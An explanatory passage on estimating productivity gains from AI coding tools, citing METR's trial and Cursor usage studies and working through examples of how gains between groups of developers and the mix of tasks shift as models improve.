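Programmers may gain less from newer tools than an old result suggests, even though the tools are better and people can ignore them when they don't help. In METR's first trial, developers were free to ignore AI and still lost time. A better model makes that less likely, but an employer that treats an old result as a minimum would need some recent evidence that its own staff were choosing well when to use AI.

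The differences in gains between groups of developers may stay more stable from one tool to the next than the size of the gains. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, less active developers had larger percentage gains with all three generations of tool, so they may well have larger gains with the next one. A company could measure a new agent's effect on one group and use the older ratio between groups to estimate its effect on the others. If juniors once gained three times as much as seniors, and seniors now gain 15%, the ratio would suggest 45% for juniors. This works only if both groups' gains changed by the same proportion, and the evidence that experienced developers accept more of agents' code is a reason to check that.

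Better models also change what people work on, and therefore the weight of each kind of task in an average. In *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, Melas-Kyriazi describes research with Sarkar on 500 companies using Cursor between July 2025 and March 2026. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* reports that developers sent 44% more messages to Cursor's agent each week after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and that the increase was concentrated in more complex tasks.

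In the example at the start of this section, the company maintaining its own product expected an overall gain of 6% because it expected a 30% gain on unfamiliar code, which made up 20% of its work. If a better agent led its programmers to take on projects they would previously have avoided, that share might rise to 40%. The overall gain would then be 12%, although the gain on the work the company used to do would still be 6%.
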